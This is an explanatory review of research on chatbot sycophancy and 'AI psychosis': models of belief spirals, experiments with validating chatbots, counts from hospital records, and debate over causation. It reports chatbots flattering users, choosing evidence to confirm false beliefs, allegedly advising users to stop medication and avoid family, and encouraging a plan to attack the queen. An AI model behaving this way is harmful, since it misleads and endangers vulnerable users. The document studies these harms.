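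Some of this harm comes from fabrication alone. A bot that always makes up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, would make about 23 per cent of unaware users certain of a false claim within 100 rounds. Those users happened to receive a run of misleading messages, whose effect later messages might well undo. A sycophantic bot prolongs such a run, because each misleading message makes the user more likely to voice the false claim again.

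### Does it help to know that the bot is sycophantic?

The user described so far reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated an informed user, who knows how the bot selects its replies and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation.

If the user knows that a truthful bot always picks the agreeable fact, a supportive reply should multiply the odds that the user's belief is true by only 1.31 instead of 1.5, because the bot could usually have found something supportive even if the belief were false. A reply that contradicts the user should count for more and divide the odds by 2.25, because the bot gives one only when it has nothing supportive to report.

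The table summarises how often users spiralled in the simulations, compared with the same user talking to an impartial bot.

| | Unaware user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| **Bot can fabricate** | More often at every sycophancy rate from 10% up, reaching half of users at 100% | More often at rates from 10% to 50%, then declining from 60% |
| **Bot is truthful** | Less often than with fabrication, but still more often from 10% up | More often from 20% up |

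The informed user does worse with the truthful bot than with the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect than inventions that always match what the user has just said. When a fabricating bot is very sycophantic, the user notices and stops learning from it, so their belief stays near 50 per cent.

Even an informed user can be misled. Chandra and colleagues compare this to *Bayesian persuasion*, a result in economics from Kamenica and Gentzkow. In their example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that will point to all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this and estimates every probability correctly, but still convicts all 60.

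However, the remaining danger to informed users is small. The model's user starts by treating all sycophancy rates as equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the chance of ever reaching 99 per cent confidence in the false claim can't be more than 1 in 99, because someone who understands a source correctly will seldom be 99 per cent sure and wrong. Chandra and colleagues answer that small risks matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people. But the model's risk applies to people who spend 100 rounds on a false claim they were undecided about, which most of those billion users never do.

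Real users may also fail to act on what they know. Allan Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, as did Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe, but both continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some evidence that education helps people resist a chatbot that argues for a political side, but a chatbot that argues against you is probably easier to resist than one that agrees with you.

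### Where the model fits and where it doesn't

The results depend heavily on the user being undecided at the start. If users initially give the false claim a 12 per cent chance instead of 50, the bot that is always sycophantic but truthful leads fewer than one in 1,000 of them to false certainty, about the same as an impartial bot does. These users mostly voice the truth, and the bot agrees with them.

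This makes the model a poor account of how outlandish beliefs begin. Someone who gives a claim a one-in-a-million chance would need 46 more favourable messages than unfavourable ones to become 99 per cent sure of it, and would almost never voice it for the bot to endorse. Torres is very unlikely to have started out undecided about whether the universe was false. He may have reached that belief through a series of claims, each only a little stranger than the last, as Brooks went from a remark about dimensions to a theory of numbers and then to broken encryption. The model has only one claim, so it can't represent such a series.

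The risk also depends on how sycophantic real chatbots are. In the model, if fewer than one reply in six is sycophantic, the replies on average move the user toward the truth, however convinced the user already is. For a truthful bot, the limit is about 42 per cent. Below these limits, spirals happen only by chance, though the simulations still found more of them than with an impartial bot.

Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate the rate of sycophancy in leading models at 50 to 70 per cent, based on a study by Fanous and colleagues. That is probably too high for plain factual errors. Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the study's overall rate of 58 per cent included cases where chatbots gave way to users who were right. The chatbots changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop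 on false claims when users keep repeating them*, described a test of seven models in which users kept repeating a falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of replies affirmed the falsehood.

Chatbots agree with users much more often when there is no fact to check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases on average. The model of spiralling therefore applies better to a quarrel with a sister, or a theory that nobody else has examined, than to an easily checked fact.

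It also leaves out everyone except the bot. If the user also hears one fact from an impartial friend for each of the bot's messages, and gives it the same weight, the truthful sycophant's average pull turns toward falsehood at 92 per cent confidence instead of 71. With two such facts per message, the average pull is toward the truth at any level of confidence. If the bot always fabricates agreement, this takes five facts per message. These are average tendencies in an artificial conversation, but they show why isolation could be as dangerous for a chatbot user as it appears to be in a household with a deluded relative.

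Each round in the model also brings a new, independent fact. But in a real conversation, a chatbot's later endorsements of a theory often repeat its earlier ones, and a careful person shouldn't count them again. People who do count repetition as evidence are more vulnerable than the model's user.

The calculation leaves out emotion and health. Brooks was barely sleeping, and lack of sleep can impair judgement whatever the chatbot says. Attachment may keep people talking to a chatbot after they have begun to doubt its replies. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, analysed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 and found users who felt unable to make decisions or manage their emotions without ChatGPT. Others complained that ChatGPT had blamed them for misunderstanding when they corrected its mistakes, which is the opposite of sycophancy. These posts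 can't show how common either experience is, but both could affect what people believe, and a model of agreement alone can't account for them.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) pair a second mathematical analysis with a matching experiment. Like the first analysis, theirs assumes a rational user who mistakes a sycophantic bot for an impartial one. The bot produces examples that would be typical if the user's current guess were correct. Suppose 100 people are each 60 per cent sure of some hypothesis. After many such examples, about 60 of them will be certain that it is true and 40 certain that it is false. Their average confidence in the hypothesis will still be 60 per cent, so the group will have learned nothing despite everyone's certainty.

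To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule. Most people guess something like "increases by two", but the rule was only that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave another sequence that was supposed to fit the rule, and the participants guessed again, three times in all. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time.

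| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on what to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

This comes close to testing the truthful sycophant on people. A person who guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 has received a correct example that can't reveal the mistake. The chatbot with no instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm the guess, so its ordinary behaviour was enough to make people less likely to notice their mistake.

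The random sequences did more to create doubt than to reveal the rule, since seven in ten people who saw them still failed to find it. About 16 per cent of that group also gave no final confidence rating, against 2 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable. People whose guesses were confirmed and people whose guesses were contradicted found the rule at rates close enough for the difference to be due to chance. The clearest result is that people became slightly more confident in wrong answers after seeing just two examples chosen by an ordinary chatbot. Participants had little reason to care about the answer, though, and the median participant finished in under six minutes.

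Flattery seems to matter less than the choice of evidence. Batista and Griffiths told another chatbot to praise participants' thinking but did not tell it which sequences to choose. The rule was found by 11.8 per cent of its users, twice the share among users of the uninstructed chatbot. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this difference directly in politics, in three experiments with 3,285 Americans (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Hedrih (2026) describes the samples and methods in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

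In the first, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, some with one told to challenge them, and some with one that had no such instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The chatbot without such instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

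The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, separated the effects of facts and validation. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to a validating chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a challenging one. When the chatbots offered only agreement or disagreement, there was no such difference. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits well with Chandra and colleagues' model, in which the user also changes their mind because of the reported facts, not the compliment. Participants also tended to see the validating chatbot as unbiased, the same mistaken assumption that makes the unaware user in the model vulnerable.

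### Compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues found much larger effects than Rathje and colleagues, but they compared agreement with disapproval. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

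The other two experiments asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Agreement raised the rating by 2.07 points in one and 1.55 in the other. The effects may have been this large because people find it easier to change their minds about an imaginary dispute than a real one. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI instead of a person made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Merely labelling a message as AI-written is therefore unlikely to turn people into the model's informed user, who knows how the bot selects what to report.

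With only these two kinds of reply, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from endorsement making people surer and how much from disapproval making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often read neutral replies as implied approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other party in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. These results suggest that disapproval accounts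 for a good part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. But if people take neutral replies as approval, the neutral chatbot may have been mildly sycophantic too.

A control group that doesn't talk to a chatbot avoids this problem, and the largest experiment with such a group gave a result that few researchers expected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

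The chatbots were sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the arguments they raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet the conversations drew people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbots to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77 per cent and the conversations no longer drew people together, but people still did not move further apart than those who had no conversation. Of the 249 experts they asked for predictions, 82 per cent had expected ordinary chatbots to drive people apart.

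Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have usually already thought of the arguments for their own leaning, so they learn more from the 38 per cent that oppose it. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, however, every fact carries the same weight, so a user who heard 62 per cent support would become steadily more confident. The chatbots also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer, which would be hard to explain if they had only made people hesitate.

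These results make it unlikely that ordinary chatbots push most people to extremes on most questions. They are consistent with *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which found that chatbots told to argue for a side shifted political views, while those without such instructions had no detectable effect. But few people care much about how to share three dollars with a stranger. A person with a grand theory wants it to be true, and may have no opposing arguments to hear if no one but the chatbot has discussed it.

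### Weeks of conversation

The small effect of a single short conversation might build up over time or soon fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to a persuasive GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of agreement fades at a similar rate, the four-point gain in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found would shrink to about one and a half points in a month, unless further conversations renewed it.

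In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or were in a control group with no chatbot. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the sessions. The sycophantic chatbot also did not lead people to rate themselves significantly higher than the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found such an effect after brief political conversations.

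Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people. The differences are small, but people who ask friends and family for advice less often have fewer chances to hear from someone who might correct a false belief the chatbot has agreed with.

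*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) demonstrated a feedback loop that does not depend on agreement, in experiments with 1,401 people. The researchers trained an AI system on human judgements that leaned slightly one way, such as whether a set of faces looked more sad than happy. The system exaggerated the bias, and people who then worked with it became more biased, to a greater degree than people who worked with other people. The bias passed from one group of people to another through the training data, so no one was hearing their own opinion back. Still, the experiments show that people can absorb a machine's bias without flattery or argument.

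None of these trials resembles Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so it lacked the long context that seems to matter so much in the chat logs. The researchers also chose the topics or offered a list of everyday ones, so participants had little opportunity to develop a theory of the universe.

Trials of this size would probably miss a rare catastrophe. If three weeks of sycophantic conversation caused a delusional spiral in one user in 1,000, and a quarter of the 1,364 participants had the sycophantic chatbot, there would be a 71 per cent chance of seeing no cases. An average change close to zero therefore does not rule out severe harm to a very small number of people.

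## How often are chatbots involved in psychosis, and do they cause it?

Medical records cover far more people than any trial, so they are better for finding rare, severe harm. Researchers have searched them for *AI psychosis*, a label journalists and clinicians use for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with chatbot use. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions or hallucinations. AI psychosis is not a diagnosis and has no hospital code, so these searches depend on what doctors happened to write in their notes.

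### Searching doctors' notes

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for words related to AI in notes from December 2022 to April 2026 and kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. Two of the researchers then read the notes and removed accidental matches, which left 73 people.

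Seventeen of the 73 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to find recipes. Another 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use. In the remaining 28, chatbot use seemed to have made the psychosis worse, and Bergson and colleagues counted only these as AI psychosis. They were 0.013 per cent of the patients, or about one in 7,700.

The true number could well be higher, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if somebody mentions it and the doctor writes it down. NEJM Clinician describes a survey of 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 63 per cent of those who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had told no one. But some of the 28 may not belong in the count. The researchers had to judge from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had made someone worse, and a doctor who has read about AI psychosis may be quicker to blame the chatbot.

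An earlier Danish study covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients up to June 2025. The researchers, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched patients' notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Only 11 of those 38 cases mainly involved delusions. The rest involved self-harm, eating disorders and other problems. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

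In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says the 38 cases are only a small part of the total. Harmful chatbot use appeared in the notes more often over time, but he accepts that this was probably partly because staff became more aware of the technology.

Clinicians' impressions differ. According to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected to see many patients after reading the news, but they never came. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, described 12 of his inpatients in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*. Both experiences are compatible with the Vanderbilt figure. At that rate, a psychiatrist with 500 patients would have a 6 per cent chance of seeing at least one case in more than three years, though a specialist in psychosis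 should see more.

Surveys of clinicians have so far provided more evidence about what they worry chatbots could do than about cases they have seen. Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that 97 per cent of the 1,242 psychologists surveyed by the American Psychological Association in April 2026 believed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or dysfunction.

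### Rates that look alike

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) note in *Characterizing the spiral* that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the first figure amounts to about half a million people. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found severe distortion of reality in fewer than one in 1,000.

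| Source | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis seemed worse with chatbot use | Mental health patients, over 40 months | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | Patients with any potential harm from chatbots | Psychiatric patients, over 33 months | 0.07% |
| The same study | Patients with potential harm involving delusions | The same patients | 0.02% |
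| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in one week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Messages with such signs | All messages | 0.01% |
| Claude analysis | Conversations with severe distortion of reality | All conversations studied | Under 0.1% |

Bergson and colleagues' estimate is close only to OpenAI's figure for messages, although they write that it "converges" with OpenAI's estimate. Theirs is a share of patients, which can't be used to confirm a share of messages, just as the share of drivers who crash in a year can't be used to confirm the share of journeys that end in a crash. The Danish total matches OpenAI's figure for users almost exactly, but this is also a coincidence, since most of the Danish cases did not involve psychosis.

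OpenAI and the hospitals also counted different things. OpenAI's figure would include a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and tells ChatGPT he is being persecuted, even if the chatbot did him no harm or helped him. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many people ChatGPT has made ill. The yearly rate can't be worked out from the weekly rate alone, either. It would still be 0.07 per cent if the same people showed signs every week, but it could approach 3.6 per cent if they were different people each week.

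False alarms are another problem, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose one user in 10,000 has such an emergency, and the detection system detects every case but also flags six healthy users in every 10,000. The measured rate will be 0.07 per cent, and six out of seven flagged users will be false alarms.

Bergson and colleagues describe the Vanderbilt rate as the rate among people diagnosed with psychosis, but they divided by everyone who had received mental health care, including people with anxiety or depression. If 5 per cent of those patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among that 5 per cent would be 0.26 per cent, 20 times as high. None of these figures gives the risk for a person who uses a chatbot, because none compares users with similar people who don't use one.

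### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor and object

Even a perfect count would combine very different cases, so Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis. The examples below are from the Harvard Gazette, and the last column shows how Bergson and colleagues classified their 28 patients. One patient fitted none of the roles.

| Role | Meaning | Example | Vanderbilt patients |
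|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The chatbot sets off psychosis in someone who was previously healthy | A person unlikely to develop the illness shows signs of it after starting to use a chatbot | 3 |
| Amplifier | The chatbot makes existing symptoms worse | A patient who was doing well stays up all night in a chatbot romance, sleeps less and withdraws from other people | 18 |
| Coauthor | User and chatbot develop a harmful story over many exchanges | A young man breaks into Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his plan | 0 |
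| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot | A person developing schizophrenia comes to believe that the chatbot has supernatural powers | 6 |

The roles can overlap, since someone who thinks a chatbot is divine may also become more ill by talking to it all night. No chatbots appeared in the coauthor role at Vanderbilt, probably because the cases came from doctors' notes. A note may record that a patient talked to ChatGPT about being watched, but it will rarely show how the story developed over hundreds of messages.

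The boundary between catalyst and amplifier is the most important one and the hardest to draw. In the Harvard Gazette, Torous limits the amplifier role to patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the role as reinforcing prodromal symptoms, the early signs that come before a full psychotic episode. Someone who had been slightly suspicious for a month before opening ChatGPT is an amplifier case by the paper's broader definition, but either a catalyst case or none at all by Torous's.

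In the Vanderbilt study, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, but the researchers classed only three patients as catalyst cases, so at least 14 people with a first episode must have gone into other categories. That may be right, because someone in a first psychotic episode may already have been unwell. Twenty-four of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment, and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. But hospital notes are a poor guide to whether a patient's first odd ideas came before or after their first long conversation with a chatbot.

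First episodes were much more common among these 28 patients (61 per cent) than among those who had used chatbots harmlessly (18 per cent) or had delusions involving AI without documented use (29 per cent). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Doctors may also ask newly psychotic patients about the past few weeks in more detail than they ask patients who have been ill for decades, and so hear about chatbot use more often.

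They also note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But the period after the release made up 57 per cent of the time they studied, so about 16 cases would have fallen in it if cases were spread evenly over time, and more would be expected because chatbot use was growing throughout.

### What would have happened without the chatbot?

The dispute over causation is about what would have happened to these patients without chatbots. If chatbots cause new illness, some patients would have stayed well. If they worsen existing illness, the patients would have been ill anyway, but later or less severely. If they only affect what the delusions are about, the patients would have become just as ill at the same time, but with different delusions.

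Few clinicians who treat psychosis think that chatbots often make healthy people ill. Torous calls catalyst cases very rare. Sakata goes further and says that AI isn't causing psychosis, but accelerates it and makes it more severe in people who are already vulnerable. Many of his 12 patients had other risk factors, including earlier mental illness, drug use, pregnancy and infection. But he also compares chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer without giving it to every smoker. Cigarettes still cause lung cancer in the ordinary medical sense, and chatbots would cause psychosis in the same sense if they brought it on in vulnerable people who would otherwise not have developed it.

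Psychiatrists commonly explain psychosis by a *stress-vulnerability model*, in which illness results from a person's predisposition combined with outside stress. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) places chatbots within this model but makes no causal claim. Under this model, finding that a patient was already vulnerable doesn't rule out that a chatbot contributed to the illness.

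The illness may also cause the chatbot use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, and that this use then makes their condition worse. A person who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, avoid friends and have urgent ideas to discuss in the middle of the night, all of which could lead them to use a chatbot more. In Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), a survey of 1,003 young adults, those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to use AI intensively and to treat it as a friend, therapist or partner. They also reported more delusion-related content in their conversations. Since the survey questioned everyone only once, it can't show whether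 the psychosis risk or the AI use came first.

Some overlap between chatbot use and psychosis is certain to occur by chance. Schizophrenia and related illnesses often begin in adolescence or early adulthood, when people also use AI most. If half of all young adults talk to a chatbot every week, about half of those who become psychotic will have talked to one in the week before, even if chatbots have no effect.

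Individual cases can't show whether chatbots cause psychosis, although some suggest that they might. One woman became psychotic again after she returned to her chatbot, but she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

### Old illness, new machine

Sceptics point out that people with psychosis have always drawn on the technology of their time in their delusions. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. His case was published in 1810. Slovenian hospital records from 1881 to 2000 show more delusions of outside control after radio and television arrived. Burns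 and colleagues studied Americans in treatment between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 patients with delusions, 104 mentioned new technology, such as hacked phones or coded messages on Instagram. The odds of such content rose by about 15 per cent a year.

Some patients had delusions about the internet without ever having used it. Similarly, the Vanderbilt data include as many patients with delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use as patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse. People can evidently have delusions about AI without talking to a chatbot, so many of these cases may have nothing to do with any conversation.

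Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, treat AI psychosis as a familiar illness in a modern form. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, also reject a new psychiatric category and describe many of the supposedly new phenomena as "old wine in new bottles". The psychologist Amy Orben urges caution more broadly in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, arguing that novels, radio and smartphones each caused similar public alarm and that the resulting research was often inefficient and ineffective.

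These arguments work well against the idea that a delusion about AI must come from AI. They work less well against the idea that chatbots make people worse, because the studies of technology delusions measured only the delusions' content, not their severity. Past panics also can't show whether the current concern is justified. Bokhari and colleagues admit the further weakness that any delusion about a new device can seem to confirm the view that only the content of delusions has changed.

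The main reply to the sceptics is that chatbots, unlike radio or television, respond to the user. Carlbring and Andersson grant that this interactivity may change the risk, so they are closer to their opponents than their title suggests. Augustin and colleagues also report allegations that chatbots have advised users to stop taking medication and to see less of family and friends. A patient who followed such advice could relapse because they had stopped treatment or lost support, whether or not the conversation had created a new kind of delusion.

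On present evidence, chatbots probably worsen psychosis in some people who already have it or are developing it. They may occasionally cause it in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, but the three catalyst cases at Vanderbilt are too few, and the notes lack too much detail, to show this.

### Who is vulnerable?

Most writing on this subject is still theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented users.

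*Jumping to conclusions* is the best studied of the proposed vulnerabilities. In the usual test, people draw coloured beads from one of two hidden jars and say when they are sure which jar the beads come from. People with delusions tend to decide after fewer beads. This could matter with an agreeable chatbot. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who gave each message double weight would become 99 per cent sure of a false claim once favourable messages outnumbered unfavourable ones by six, instead of 12. The link between hasty decisions and delusions is well supported, but nobody has shown that people who jump to conclusions fare worse with chatbots. Augustin and colleagues think the bias matters mainly for people who are already psychotic. They compare previously healthy users to people who drift into conspiracy theories or cults.

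Mania is a plausible risk factor because people in a manic state have grand ideas, talk fast and need little sleep, and a chatbot is available all night. Seven of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with documented AI use had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, compared with three of the 28 who had delusions involving AI but no documented use. With so few patients, the difference could easily be due to chance. In the Danish study, fewer than five of the 38 cases mainly involved mania or related states. Loss of sleep can also make psychosis worse, so a chatbot could do harm simply by keeping someone awake.

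Many published accounts of psychosis involving chatbots describe isolated people, as do accounts of shared delusions between relatives, but nobody knows how many isolated people use chatbots heavily without harm. It is also unclear whether chatbots cause isolation. Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in the time participants spent with others over three weeks, although probably few of the participants were close to psychosis.

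Drugs can cause psychosis on their own, which makes a combined effect of drugs and chatbots hard to detect. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. Only one of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had a diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis, but others may have taken drugs without receiving that diagnosis.

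### Studies that could settle causation

Researchers could test whether chatbots worsen existing psychosis by running a randomised trial that reduces exposure. The case report on drug-induced mania suggests a care plan that restricts chatbot access during acute illness. Hospitals could offer this plan to a randomly chosen half of willing patients and give the others their usual care. If patients with the plan recovered faster or relapsed less, chatbot use must have been making some of them worse. The trial would not require giving anyone a harmful chatbot. Random assignment would also deal with reverse causation, because the sickest patients would be equally likely to be in either group.

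New illness in healthy people is much harder to study because it is rare. Bergson and colleagues call for *prospective* studies (which follow people forward in time) with access to participants' chat logs. Suppose three in 10,000 people develop psychosis in a year, and heavy chatbot use doubles this. Researchers would have to follow about 78,000 heavy users and as many light users for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Among people at high risk, of whom perhaps one in ten develops psychosis in a year, about 200 in each group would be enough to detect a doubling. Such a study would have to measure early symptoms before heavy use begins. Otherwise, it would wrongly blame chatbots for the illness of people who turned to them because they were already falling ill.

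A chatbot company could avoid that confusion by releasing a less sycophantic model to randomly chosen users some months before everyone else. With the users' consent, independent researchers could then compare how many people in each group received a first diagnosis of psychosis. They would need medical records rather than counts of worrying messages, because users might write fewer delusional messages to a chatbot that disagrees with them and still be just as ill.

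## How far does a user with a chatbot resemble two people who share a delusion?

If chatbots do worsen some people's psychosis, the closest precedent in psychiatry is *folie à deux*, a delusion that passes between two people. Dohnány and colleagues build their account on this comparison. They describe a process of bidirectional belief amplification, in which a sycophantic chatbot validates a person's suspicion in the tone of a confident, well-informed friend, while the person grows more attached to the chatbot and sees less of other people. They argue that in the extreme this resembles a *folie à deux*. They also call it a "single-person echo chamber", which is not quite the same thing because only one believer is involved.

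### What the simulation measured

Each conversation in Dohnány and colleagues' simulation began with the same complaint, that the user's team had not invited them to lunch. The simulation used 30 pairings of a user persona with a chatbot persona, and each pair talked ten times. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. The researchers then tested whether one side's rating predicted the other side's next rating, after allowing for each side's own earlier paranoia. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user.

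If these coefficients are in points on the rating scale, a user message that is one point more paranoid makes the chatbot's reply 0.45 points more paranoid, and that reply makes the user's next message about 0.17 points more paranoid. The effect would therefore fade if each side responded only to the other's last message. For paranoia to keep growing, each side's earlier messages must also sustain the paranoia in its later ones, as they seem to do in real chat logs, or something else must increase it. The chatbots' instructions may have increased it, since some gave the chatbot a persona that reinforced paranoia.

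The 0.450 figure is more useful because it measures how a chatbot adapts to a suspicious user, whereas the 0.374 figure comes from a model playing the user.

### Comparing the two kinds of pair

| Feature | Two people who share a delusion | User and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the belief | The inducer, by definition | Either |
| Closeness | Usually exists before the delusion | Often develops during the conversations |
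| Isolation | About two thirds of published pairs | Common in reports of harm, but often recorded as a result |
| Dependence | The induced person may need the inducer's care | The user may rely on the chatbot, which needs nothing from the user |
| Elaboration | Both may add details | Both add details, and the chatbot may write far more |
| Life outside the pair | Both have one | Only the user has one |
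| Separation | Helps some induced people | Known only from individual cases |

The largest collection of reports about chatbot users comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 responses to the group's online survey, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of the responses clearly described delusions.

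Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, but it appeared in only 20 per cent of reports. The nine people Yang and colleagues interviewed often started with practical tasks, and some later formed romantic attachments they had not sought. A sister or husband is already close before a shared delusion begins, but a user's attachment to a chatbot can grow along with the belief, which makes it harder to say that one led to the other.

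Isolation appeared in 56.8 per cent of the 185 reports. The published difference between reports from users and those from other people implies rates of about 31 and 84 per cent respectively. Users may not have noticed their own withdrawal, but the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, which probably raised the 84 per cent figure. Morrin and colleagues count isolation as an outcome, so the survey doesn't show how many people were isolated before they started using a chatbot.

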